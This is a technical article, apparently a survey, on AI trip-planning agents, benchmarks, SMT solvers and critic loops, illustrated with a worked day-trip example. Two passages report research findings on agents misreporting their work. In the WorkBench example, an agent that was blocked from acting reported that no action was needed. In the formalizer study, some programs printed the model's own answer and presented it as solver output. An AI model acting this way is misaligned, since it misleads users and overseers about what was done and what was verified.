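The cheapest flights, Out 1 and Back 3, cost $175 together, but neither works. To catch Out 1, the traveller would have to be at the airport by 10:15, but the taxi gets her there at 10:45. Back 3 lands at 21:15, when she should already be home.

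She can make any departure from 11:45 on if she takes a taxi from the office, or from 12:00 on if she takes the train. In B, she needs 20 minutes to leave the airport and 40 to reach the client, so she has to land by 14:30 local time. Out 3 would get her to the client at 16:15, 45 minutes late. That leaves Out 2, which gets her there at 15:15.

After the meeting, she reaches airport B at 18:10 and can take any flight that departs at 19:10 or later, which rules out Back 1. Back 2 lands at 19:45, and she leaves the airport at 20:05. A taxi brings her home at 20:40. The train would arrive at 21:05, five minutes too late.

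The two flights, the two taxis in B and the taxi home come to $180 + 170 + 40 + 25 = 415$ dollars. A taxi to the airport in the morning raises the total to $440, which is over the limit. The train raises it to $420.

| Condition | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| She can catch the outbound flight and reach the meeting on time | 12 |
| She can catch the return flight and land before 21:00 | 4 |
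| She is home by 21:00 | 2 |
| The total is at most $425 | 1 |

The price of the evening flight therefore determines how she travels in the morning. A planner that fixes one leg at a time could reasonably start with the taxi, which gives her 15 more minutes at the airport for $20, and find only at the end that the day is over budget. It then has to reconsider the taxi. She could instead save the $20 in the evening, which also brings the total to $420 but gets her home at 21:05. Code can check all 36 combinations instantly, and a solver can handle the same conditions when they are written in a formal language, but a model that works in prose has to keep track of which decisions are still open.

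### Time zones

Here is the one valid schedule on both clocks.

| Step | Time in A | Time in B |
|---|---|---|
| Call ends, train to the airport | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| At airport A | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Out 2 departs | 12:00 | 13:00 |
| Out 2 lands | 13:15 | 14:15 |
| At the client's office | 14:15 | 15:15 |
| Meeting | 14:30 to 16:30 | 15:30 to 17:30 |
| At airport B | 17:10 | 18:10 |
| Back 2 departs | 18:30 | 19:30 |
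| Back 2 lands | 19:45 | 20:45 |
| Home by taxi | 20:40 | 21:40 |

Suppose the planner copies 14:30 from the calendar and compares it with arrival times in B without converting it. It then calculates that the traveller has to land by 13:30, so it rejects Out 2, the only valid outbound flight. Out 1 would bring her to the client at exactly 14:30, but she can't catch it, so the planner would classify the trip as impossible.

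The same mistake makes a bad return flight look good. If the meeting appears to end at 16:30 in B, she seems able to take any flight from 18:10 on, including Back 1, which saves $80. But she would actually reach the airport 35 minutes before Back 1 leaves.

A planner can avoid both errors by storing every time with its UTC offset and converting all times to one clock before comparing them. If A is at UTC−6 and B is at UTC−5, 14:30−06:00 and 15:30−05:00 are the same moment. The offset has to be the one for the day of travel, because the clocks may change between the booking and the trip.

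Checking flight durations is a quick way to catch time-zone errors. Each flight takes 1 hour 15 minutes, but subtracting the printed times gives 2 hours 15 minutes for the outbound flights and 15 minutes for the return flights. A two-hour difference between directions is a strong sign that somebody has subtracted times in different zones.

### Transfer buffers

None of the tools returned the 60 minutes to allow before departure or the 20 minutes to allow after landing, so the planner or its developer has to add them. Without them, Out 1, Back 1 and two train rides appear to make a workable plan that costs $235 and gets the traveller home at 20:00. That is $185 less than the valid plan, but it gives her only 15 minutes at the airport in the morning and 35 in the evening.

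Planners often leave out transfers. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning trips for several people, breaks down the invalid plans of four models. Missing transport within a city is the most common error by an order of magnitude. In *TREK* (2026), a set of 800 trip-planning tasks, strong agents also differ from weak ones in whether a day's activities and journeys fit into the day.

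A fixed buffer is a crude allowance for delays. The valid plan leaves no spare time beyond the buffer at airport A, 15 minutes before the meeting, 20 minutes at airport B and 20 minutes before the deadline at home. If the morning train is ten minutes late, the traveller will probably still catch her flight, but she will have 50 minutes at the airport instead of the required 60. The taxi would give her a margin of 15 minutes but put her $15 over budget. A good planner would tell her about that option, since she may prefer to raise the budget. It could also recalculate the day with the slower ride times that some map services return, and list the connections that fail.

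### Carrying results forward

All the facts in this example fit on one page, but a longer trip can take dozens of calls, and the planner may need the first result when it makes its last decision. Developers use four main methods to keep results available.

| Method | What the model reads when it chooses | How a fact gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every call and every result | The model overlooks it among thousands of words |
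| Notes | Entries that the model chose to save | The model didn't save it, or saved a number without its meaning |
| Structured table | Fields that code copied from each result | The table has no column for it |
| Summary from another agent | A short message | The other agent didn't know that it mattered |

Facts also get swapped. In the worked example, 14:30 is the start of the meeting in A's time and also the latest possible landing in B's time. A note that contains only "14:30" invites confusion. A structured entry keeps the two apart:

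```
{"fact": "meeting_start",  "value": "14:30-06:00", "source": "calendar"}
{"fact": "latest_landing", "value": "14:30-05:00", "source": "calculated"}
```

The planner can also use the source field to identify what needs recalculating after a change. If the meeting moves, it has to recalculate the landing time but can keep the flight prices as they are.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on a benchmark called MemoryArena. Each of its 270 group trips starts from a finished TravelPlanner itinerary for one person. Five to eight others then join one at a time, with requests that refer to earlier choices. One might want to have dinner with an earlier traveller on the second day, or to stay in a hotel with a better rating than that traveller's. The agent plans for one person at a time and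 relies on its memory for information about the others. That memory can be the full history, passages retrieved from it by search, or the output of a separate memory system, which usually condenses the history.

In one case, an agent given the full history did worse than an agent with a memory system. A traveller wanted a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's $48 lunch and with a higher rating. The agent with the full history received 20,042 characters of text that included the lunch, and picked a restaurant that cost $19. The agent with the memory system received 2,979 characters that included the lunch's price and the reason it mattered, and picked a suitable place for $45.

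In another case, the summary left out where and when the group was travelling, so the agent searched for flights from New York on 1 March 2026, although the trip started in St. Petersburg on 16 March 2022. Agents with the full history or with retrieval got the search right.

Full history did best on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it met 89% of the constraints, compared with 42% and 47% for two retrieval systems and 12% and 15% for two memory systems. With GPT-5-mini, the gap between full history and retrieval was much smaller. Full history met 52% of the constraints, the retrieval systems met 45% to 51%, and the memory systems met 0% to 36%. No method produced a group trip that was correct for everyone.

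He and colleagues also tested constraints that depend on a chain of earlier choices. Even with the full history available, the pass rate fell from 48% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest, counting only cases in which the agent had got the earlier links right. In another test, they gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps and a short account of how to reach them, which raised the score on group travel by only five percentage points. Losing facts is therefore only part of the difficulty, because agents also fail to use facts they have.

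### Splitting the work among agents

A developer can give flights, hotels and restaurants to separate agents so that each has less text to read, but each agent then sees only the part of the others' work that they report. In the day trip, one agent might handle the morning and report "Out 2 with taxis, $225". Another might report "Back 2 with taxis, $215". Both answers are reasonable, but the total is $440, and an agent that sees only these two messages can't determine that a train would save $20.

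Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe this trade-off with the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress data while keeping the part that is useful for a task. Let $M_i$ be everything in agent $i$'s context and $m_i$ the message it passes on. The gain from splitting at that point is

$$G_i = H(M_i \mid m_i) - \beta\,\Delta_i(m_i)$$

The first term measures how much of the context the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next agent has less to read. $\Delta_i$ measures how much of the omitted information the next agent needed:

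$$\Delta_i(m_i) = I(M_i; Y \mid m_i, X)$$

Here $X$ is the next agent's task, $Y$ is the result it should reach, and the right-hand side is the information about $Y$ that the full context adds to the message and the task. The weight $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, which handle long contexts better and so gain less from short ones. If the message contains the whole context, both terms are zero and the separate agents can do exactly what a single agent would, so all gains and losses come from what the messages omit.

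To test the idea, Yu and colleagues compared three arrangements with the same step limit. In the first, a single agent does everything. In the second, a single agent works through a fixed series of subtasks and keeps the full context. In the third, separate agents do the same subtasks and exchange short messages. Comparing the second and third isolates the effect of the messages.

For TravelPlanner, the transport agent chooses the cities and passes their names to the agents for lodging, restaurants and attractions. The table gives the share of 180 plans that met every constraint of each kind.

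| Model | Constraints | One agent | Subtasks, shared context | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Commonsense | 12.8% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hard | 5.6% | 1.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | All (final pass rate) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Commonsense | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hard | 43.3% | 48.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All (final pass rate) | 8.9% | 11.7% | 5.6% |

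Splitting helped GPT-4o-mini throughout. It also helped Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the three models, meet commonsense constraints, most of which concern one part of the trip. But the number of Qwen3.5-27B's plans that met the hard constraints fell from 88 to 46, because hard constraints include the budget, which depends on every part. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced no fully correct plan in any arrangement.

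In one request, a traveller wanted three days in Tucson, starting from Oakland, for at most $1,400. The separate agents that searched for flights, rooms and meals never received this limit. With Qwen3.5-27B, they produced a plan for $1,599, while the agent with shared context stayed within the limit. With GPT-4o-mini, the separate agents stayed within the limit, but the agent with shared context left out the hotel. None of the four plans is usable, because each has the traveller fly to Tucson and drive home in her own car, which breaks TravelPlanner's rule on conflicting transport.

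A wrong date can go unnoticed when one agent looks things up and another makes the changes. In one example from WorkBench, a test of office tasks, a user asked on Thursday 30 November 2023 for a task due "next Friday", which the answer key takes as 8 December. With Qwen3.5-27B, the first agent turned the phrase into 1 December. Its message to the second agent had a field for the date but none for the user's words, so the second agent could not notice the mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the first agent worked out the right date, tried to create the task itself, found that it wasn't allowed to, and reported that no action was needed. Agents with shared context got it right with both models. Over 210 such tasks, separate agents did worse than agents with shared context on all three models, by 0.5, 8.6 and 1.4 percentage points.

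The results fit the theory, but they don't test its formula. Yu and colleagues did not measure $\beta$, and they judged how much each task's messages would have to contain from the task's structure. The loss on TravelPlanner also depends on the choice not to give every agent the budget, which would take only a few words to add to their instructions. More direct evidence comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household, where they removed the locations and states of objects from the messages. All three models' success rates fell, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

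The cases suggest that a travel planner should pass on the user's own words along with any interpretation of them, give every agent the limits that apply to the whole trip, and report the rejected options with their prices. Splitting work among agents is safest for lookups that don't affect each other. On WideSearch, where agents fill in separate parts of a table, splitting the work made the entries more accurate with all three models.

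### NATURAL PLAN

NATURAL PLAN, which supplies all the facts in the request, tests only the choice of a combination. Zheng and colleagues built three tasks:

- **Trip planning** (1,600 problems) asks for the order in which to visit 3 to 10 European cities, using only direct flights and keeping to fixed dates in some of them.
- **Meeting planning** (1,000 problems) asks for a route through San Francisco that meets as many friends as possible. There are up to ten, each available at one place for a limited time.
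- **Calendar scheduling** (1,000 problems) asks for a free half hour or hour, either for two to seven people on one day or for two people over one to five days.

In one calendar problem, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on a Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00, and Melissa from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00. Both are free from 9:30 to 10:00, 11:00 to 12:00 and 16:00 to 17:00. The task is to find the earliest time, so the answer is 9:30.

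In 2024, no model solved half of the problems in any task. The table compares that year's best scores with the newest available, which come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Both newer models answered without tools or a solver, and their developers have since released stronger models.

| Task | Best score in 2024 | Gemini-3-flash | GPT-5.4 |
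|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 34.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 98.4% | 5.3% |
| Meeting planning | 47.0% (GPT-4) | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 48.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 93.0% | 82.9% |

The 2024 models did much worse on larger problems. All five scored below 5% on trips with ten cities, and none reached 10% on meeting problems with more than eight friends. This is partly because three cities can be visited in 6 orders and ten in 3,628,800. Adding people or days to a calendar problem lowered scores less. Asking the models to check and correct their own trip plans lowered their scores. Increasing the number of solved examples in the request from 1 to 800 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on trips from 2.7% to 39.9%.

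GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trips, probably more because it counts days differently from the benchmark than because it can't plan. NATURAL PLAN counts a travel day as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city. If travel days are counted that way, the trip to Reykjavik, London and Bucharest has no solution.

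The old and new scores are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues used a script to compare each answer with the reference, while La Malfa and colleagues ran 50 problems per task three times and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the answers matched. When the same judge graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the meeting-planning score varied by 12 percentage points, but that is far too little to explain a rise from 34.8% to 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated for leading models.

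Zheng and colleagues meant each trip and calendar problem to have only one solution, but *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports many trips that met every constraint but scored zero because they visited the cities in a different valid order from the reference answer. The older scores may therefore be somewhat too low.

Calendar scores can also err in the other direction and give a model too much credit. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) reports that models given problems with several correct answers keep returning the same one, which for calendars is usually the earliest time. A model with that tendency would answer 9:30 for Gerald and Melissa even if it had missed the request for the earliest slot. In a real planner, the same tendency can hide a later slot that the user would have preferred.

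NATURAL PLAN also leaves out much of what made the day trip hard, including prices and time zone conversions. Models still struggle with problems whose conditions are more closely linked. The 150 tasks in *WorldTravel* (2026) average more than 15 connected time constraints. Even when models received all the data they needed, only 36.67% of their plans for the most tightly linked tasks were feasible.

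## Giving the search and arithmetic to a solver

A solver needs the day trip's conditions stated formally, so the language model first writes them as constraints. Tools supply the flights, rides and prices, and the solver looks for values that meet every constraint. Unlike a critic, which only checks a finished draft, a solver produces the plan.

### The day trip as inequalities

Several of these planners rely on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The "theories" add statements about other things, such as numbers, so one formula can combine "she takes the taxi or the train" with "the total is at most $425". For constraints like these, an SMT solver with enough time either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

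To encode the day trip, put every time on A's clock and count in minutes after midnight. The call then ends at 600 and the meeting starts at 870. Let $d_o$, $l_o$ and $p_o$ be the departure, landing and price of the outbound flight, and $p_b$ the price of the return flight. The morning ride takes $r_m$ minutes and costs $c_m$, and the evening ride home costs $c_e$. Three of the conditions are:

$$
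\begin{aligned}
600 + r_m + 60 &\le d_o && \text{(she catches the outbound flight)}\\
l_o + 20 + 40 &\le 870 && \text{(she reaches the meeting)}\\
p_o + p_b + 40 + c_m + c_e &\le 425 && \text{(she stays within the budget)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Two similar inequalities cover catching the return flight and getting home by 21:00. The tool results determine which values go with each option. If the solver picks Out 2, then $d_o = 720$, $l_o = 795$ and $p_o = 180$. If it picks the morning train, then $r_m = 60$ and $c_m = 5$, and the left side of the first line is exactly 720.

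Here is the first condition in Python code for Z3, a free SMT solver from Microsoft:

```python
taxi = Bool("taxi_in_the_morning")
ride = If(taxi, 45, 60)
s.add(600 + ride + 60 <= departs_out)
```

An SMT solver can rule out many combinations without trying each one. In simplified terms, one part picks a set of choices and another checks the arithmetic. Suppose the first part picks Out 2, Back 2 and a taxi at both ends of the day. The total is $440, so the solver records that these four choices can't occur together and never tries that combination again. In a week-long trip with hundreds of other variables, one such record can eliminate an enormous number of plans.

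### From a request to solver code

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a planner of this type for TravelPlanner. It works in four steps:

1. The language model rewrites the request as a list of steps in plain English. Its prompt contains three hand-written examples, each divided into nine sections on matters such as cities, dates and transport.
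2. The model turns each step into Python code, which calls the search functions for cities, flights, attractions and so on, and passes constraints to Z3.
3. Z3 searches for up to 30 minutes.
4. The model writes the result as an itinerary, or explains why there isn't one.

The model has to adapt the examples to new trips. In one example, a three-day trip has two journeys between cities, on the first and last days. For a five-day trip to two cities, the model correctly wrote that there are three journeys, with the extra one on some day in between.

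The table gives the final pass rates. Hao and colleagues took the GPT-4 baselines from the original TravelPlanner study.

| Method | Model | Validation (180 requests) | Test (1,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gathers facts, then plans | GPT-4 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Model plans from supplied facts | GPT-4 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Model plans from supplied facts | o1-preview | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Model writes code for Z3 | Mistral Large | 66.7% | 67.8% |
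| Model writes code for Z3 | GPT-4 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Model writes code for Z3 | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% | 93.9% |

When GPT-4 first summarised each request in a fixed set of fields, its rates rose to 98.9% and 97.0%.

Better search explains only part of the gap. The hand-written examples also cover TravelPlanner's own constraint types, including commonsense rules that the baseline models had to infer, such as never eating at the same restaurant twice. The solver also made the weaker system, Mistral Large, fail mostly by returning no plan, which is usually better for a traveller than a wrong one. It delivered a plan for only 69.9% of the test requests, but 97.0% of those plans were correct.

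With GPT-4, an average request cost $0.74 and took about four minutes. Writing the code took 167 seconds of that, and the Z3 solver took only 38. The 30-minute limit cut off 1.3% of requests.

### When no plan exists

If a language model fails to find a plan, one may still exist. A solver can prove that no plan exists and return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together.

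Suppose the traveller in the day trip has to be home by 20:00 instead of 21:00. The core then contains just two conditions, catching the return flight and meeting the deadline. Only Back 1 lands early enough, and it leaves too soon after the meeting. A larger budget wouldn't help, so a planner shouldn't suggest one.

Suppose she keeps the 21:00 deadline but has only $400. All five conditions are in the core, because dropping any one makes it possible to meet the other four. She could arrive late for the meeting, get home late or spend $20 more, and the solver has no basis for choosing among these.

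Hao and colleagues' system uses the core to start a conversation with the user. In one case, Z3 reported that the first journey, from St. Petersburg to Rockford, had no valid flight. The model confirmed this with a flight lookup, searched for destinations that did have flights, and suggested one. The user can accept a suggestion, reject it or state a preference. The model then edits the code and Z3 runs again.

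Hao and colleagues tested the process on 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and 12 impossible versions of TravelPlanner requests. Simulated users either agreed to everything or refused to change one thing, such as the budget. Within 20 rounds, the system reached a feasible plan in 81.6% of the Christmas cases and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner cases. Within ten rounds, the rates were 78.6% and 85.0%, and they fell to 63.7% and 80% when the model didn't receive Z3's reasons. Without the solver, they fell to about 25%, but that version had only one attempt, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution.

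### Requests that people wrote themselves

TravelPlanner's hard constraints come from a list of five, so they are fairly easy to translate. In *ChinaTravel*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected requests through questionnaires and found many constraints that no such list covers, such as a limit on the cost of meals alone or a deadline for reaching Shanghai on the second day.

They therefore designed a small constraint language. It resembles Python and has 35 basic functions, which return facts such as an activity's type, cost or end time. A constraint is a short program that combines these functions. For a limit of 1,000 yuan on meals, the program adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and checks that the total is at most 1,000. The same language can express preferences, such as visiting as many attractions as possible. Because each constraint is a program,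 running it on a finished plan also scores the plan.

The benchmark's database covers ten Chinese cities, with 5,770 trains, 720 flights and more than 12,000 attractions, restaurants and hotels. In the planner that Shao and colleagues built for it, a language model translates the request into the constraint language, with up to five rounds of corrections from a syntax checker. A search program then adds one activity at a time, using the model's ranking of places to decide what to try first, and backtracks when a constraint fails. The search can run for up to five minutes per request.

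With DeepSeek-V3, this planner satisfied every constraint for 37.0% of 154 human requests. The best model-only method, which had no search program or separate checker, did so for 2.6%. On a larger set of 1,000 human requests, the planner's rate was 23.3%. With GPT-4o, the planner's rate was 27.9% on the smaller set and 11.3% on the larger one, at about $0.31 per request. The most expensive model-only method cost $2.43 per request and produced no correct plans.

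Shao and colleagues' results suggest that search is at least as big a problem as translation, which they identify as the main bottleneck. When they supplied perfect translations, the rate on the 154 requests rose only from 37.0% to 45.4%. About 42% of the requests still received no plan, probably in many cases because the five-minute limit was too short.

The choice of solver also affects the size of problem that can be solved in practice. Shao and colleagues adapted an earlier system, TTG, which uses mixed-integer linear programming to optimise a total under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A two-day trip with just 22 candidate places and one-hour time slots required about 600,000 constraints. The solver found solutions within 15 minutes for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

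### Finding the best plan, not just a valid one

A tourist with eight hours usually can't see all ten places on her list, so planning her day means choosing which to leave out. *TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 suggest places in a city, rate each from 1 to 10 and estimate how long to spend there. A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, then finds the one-day itinerary with the highest total rating.

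GPT-4 received the same information and planned the same 100 days itself, but only 14 of its plans were valid. Most of the others cut visits short, and one allowed 15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of three hours. Even when de la Rosa and colleagues ignored such violations, the classical planner's total rating was higher in 79 cases. However, the travel times were random numbers between 15 and 60 minutes, so the test doesn't show how well either approach works with real travel times. The method also slows down quickly as the number of places grows. Planning took less than a second with up to about ten places, but with 18 places in Rome it took up to 800 seconds longer than GPT-4.

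### Starting from a draft

*Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a system Google developed for itinerary suggestions in its search engine. The model drafts an itinerary that reflects the user's wishes, instead of turning them into constraints, and an algorithm then looks for a feasible plan as close to the draft as possible.

A Gemini model first lists activities, with a suggested duration and importance for each. The system adds current opening hours and travel times, and retrieves other relevant activities as possible substitutes. It then optimises the trip in two stages.

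In the first stage, the algorithm finds the best one-day schedule for every set of activities up to a certain size and scores each set. A set scores well if it is feasible and resembles the draft, and an impossible day scores zero. Zhai and Awasthi use dynamic programming, which saves the answers to small problems and reuses them in larger ones. For example, a program can store the earliest time at which the traveller can finish a given set of activities, ending with a particular one. To add another activity, it uses only that time, the journey time and the opening hours. Eight activities have 40,320 possible orders but only 1,024 combinations of a set and a last activity.

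The second stage assigns a set $S_i$ to each of the $D$ days. If $q_i(S_i)$ is the score of that set on day $i$, the aim is

$$\max_{S_1,\ldots,S_D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i(S_i) \quad \text{with no activity in more than one set}$$

Finding the best solution can take far too long, so the algorithm uses local search. It starts from the draft and swaps activities between pairs of days as long as the total score rises. In one example, the draft has the traveller arrive at a science museum after closing time. The algorithm moves the museum to an earlier slot on day 1, which makes room on day 2 for a hike that the draft had put on day 3. The hike is closer to the other activities on day 2.

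Two requests show what the model and the algorithm each contribute. The first was for a weekend in New York with lesser-known museums and no large crowds. The full system suggested places such as the Museum of the Moving Image and the New York Transit Museum. Without the model's draft, the algorithm also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim. The second request was for art museums and panoramic views in San Francisco. The model chose suitable places, including the de Young museum and Coit Tower, but one day involved a long journey across the city. The algorithm regrouped the activities by area.

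This design can handle a wish such as "avoid large crowds" without a definition of a crowd, because the wish shapes the draft. But it guarantees less, because local search can stop at a plan that no single exchange improves, even when a better one exists, and it can't prove that a request is impossible. Zhai and Awasthi give no pass rates, so nobody can compare their system directly with the solver-based ones.

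### Errors in translation

A solver guarantees only that its plan meets the constraints it was given. If the code for the day trip left out the airport buffers, for example, Z3 could return the unworkable $235 plan.

Hao and colleagues found errors of this type when they tried their method on four other tasks. In one, the model had to choose the blocks with the highest total score but left out the requirement that they be different, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly. In a warehouse task, the code mixed up the stations' identifiers with their positions in a list and minimised the wrong distances. In other runs, it set one variable to two values at once. This contradiction produced no plan, so the error was visible, but the other two mistakes led to plausible answers.

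Automatic correction can make a translation worse. In ChinaTravel, three smaller models tended to drop constraints over successive rounds of syntax checking. A translation can pass the syntax check whether a faulty line is fixed or deleted. Unfamiliar combinations were a bigger problem. The models' translations had the right structure in 93% of cases when the combination was familiar but only 12% when it was new, and 84% of cases were new.

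Some wishes are hard to translate into constraints because they leave part of their meaning unstated. "Local cuisine" means Benbang dishes in Shanghai and something else in Beijing. A family whose children can't eat spicy food probably wants to avoid Sichuan restaurants but may not say so. Shao and colleagues found that 78.4% of the constraints in their 1,000 human requests required this kind of inference, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner.

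Defaults, such as the assumption that a museum is open on a Tuesday unless there is a closure notice, are another weak point. Ordinary logic doesn't treat an unstated fact as false, so a solver can't conclude that the museum is open unless the code states that there is no notice. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model that wrote SMT code solved 84.0% and 72.2% of two sets of large logic puzzles, but only about 35% of problems that involved defaults and exceptions, where guessing would score 33.3%. With answer set programming, a formal language designed for such rules, the same approach scored 92.9% and 84.3% on the two versions of those problems.

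The most serious doubts about solvers come from real usage. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests to Trip.com's planning service. They found that 22.4% of users selected detailed constraints from a checklist, 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% wrote requests in their own words. Qu and colleagues ran ChinaTravel's planner with GPT-5.4 on 219 of the free-form requests. Only 1.8% of its outputs passed basic checks of format and accuracy, compared with 89.4% when GPT-5.4 wrote the plan directly. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the planner turning vague wishes into strict constraints that no plan could satisfy.

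The 93.9% on TravelPlanner is therefore a poor predictor of performance in an open-ended service. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* says that solver-based methods soon solved the benchmark, and Shao and colleagues argue that its fixed templates hide the difficulty of understanding what users want. Hao and colleagues showed that their method can extend to new constraints, such as non-stop flights and particular airlines, but a developer had to describe each new type in the prompt.

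### Reasoning models that write their own code

Newer models can answer many planning problems directly, so the alternative to using a solver is now stronger than it was with GPT-4. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers from six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with programs the same models wrote in ordinary Python or for Z3. The tests covered NATURAL PLAN's three tasks and a set of logic puzzles. A model could revise its program up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan.

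The four reasoning models did worse when writing a program than when answering directly in 12 of 16 comparisons. Across all the models, Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because training data contains far more ordinary Python. Programs also failed more often as the number of constraints grew, although the solver should make additional constraints easier to handle. In a sample of failed programs, most errors were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. Revision rarely helped with these errors, because a program that returns a wrong plan produces no error message.

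The difference from Hao and colleagues' results is probably due in large part to the prompts. Hao and colleagues included worked examples of how to encode each type of constraint, while Amonkar and colleagues deliberately gave no example of solver code. A model that has to work out a new encoding for every request has more chances to get it wrong.

A follow-up study, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), examined what reasoning models do before they write the code, using 2,000 attempts by three models. In 85% of the attempts, the model started to solve the problem in its written reasoning, and this work took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most programs then computed the answer again. About 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the model's own answer, for example by printing it, so the solver's guarantee no longer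 applied. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the programs that computed the answer independently.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked better. The model saw labels such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the actual names and times only when it ran. This cut the tokens used for solving by 97% without lowering accuracy. The method suits a planner with tools, since code can pass flight records to the solver without showing them to the model. But the researchers supplied the hidden values themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can extract a budget or a deadline from a user's message.

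Letting a strong model write code isn't enough either. Qu and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to plan 50 trips using scripts. It passed the format checks in 84% of cases and took 204 seconds, compared with 96% and 38 seconds when the same model answered directly. Only seven of the 50 runs contained useful code, so the result reflects the model's tendency not to write useful scripts more than the value of a solver.

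Developers can avoid much of this risk by writing and testing the encoding themselves and leaving the model to fill in the values. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 500 itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. A single call to a language model extracted the requirements, and a fixed Z3 program did the rest. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system handled 97.0% of the cases correctly, including all 125 in which no valid plan remained. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it handled 84.6% correctly and recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible cases. Both versions used the same Z3 program, so the difference must come from the extraction. A fixed encoding also covers only the constraints its developers thought of.

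Even the Z3 program's correct new plans changed many arrangements that the user had already accepted. The program solved each trip from scratch and had no term for staying close to the original itinerary, so its plans kept only about 65% of the original arrangements. A repair program that changed only what it needed to kept about 93% and succeeded almost as often, in 96.8% of cases.

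## Checking a draft plan and repairing it

Code can add up the cost of a finished itinerary almost instantly, even when finding an affordable one takes a long search. Many planners therefore let the language model write a complete draft, check it with critics and return their findings to the model. A critic is a program or model that reports what is wrong with a draft plan.

### The generate, check and revise loop

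These critics would cover most of what can go wrong in a trip:

| Critic | What it tests | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every flight, ride and hotel matches a tool result | No train from airport B to the client. Taxi: 40 minutes, $20 |
| Times | Events fit opening hours, appointments and deadlines | Home at 21:05. Deadline: 21:00 |
| Transfers | There is enough time between one item and the next | 35 minutes at airport B, 60 required. Next flight: 19:30 |
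| Budget | The looked-up prices add up to no more than the limit | Total $440. Limit: $425 |
| Stated needs | The plan meets the user's other requests | This hotel does not accept pets |

A format check runs first because the other critics can't read a plan with missing fields. The existence critic runs next because a train that doesn't exist has no price or duration.

The example below applies the loop to a faulty draft of the day trip from city A to city B. Every draft uses the correct outbound flight, Out 2, and a taxi from the client back to airport B.

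| Draft | Ride to airport A | Ride to the client | Return flight | Ride home | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxi | Train | Back 1 | Train | No such train; too little time at airport B |
| 2 | Taxi | Taxi | Back 2 | Train | Home five minutes late |
| 3 | Taxi | Taxi | Back 2 | Taxi | $15 over budget |
| 4 | Train | Taxi | Back 2 | Taxi | None |

The step from draft 3 to draft 4 is the difficult one because switching the ride home back to the train also saves enough money but recreates draft 2. The model could then alternate between drafts 2 and 3 until it runs out of rounds. In *ATLAS*, the planning agent receives every earlier failed draft with the reasons it failed, which makes such a cycle easier to avoid.

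The loop should stop when every critic passes the draft, when a draft repeats or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Unlike a solver, the loop can't prove that no plan exists, even if it reaches the maximum. If no draft has passed, the planner can show the user the best one with its remaining faults, or ask which requirement to relax.

Code is well suited to checking requirements with exact definitions, and a language model can judge the rest. *U-Define* (2026) sends hard constraints to a model checker, a program that tests a plan against formal rules, and soft constraints to a language model that rates the plan and explains its rating. The system drafts three plans at a time and lists those that violate the fewest hard constraints first.

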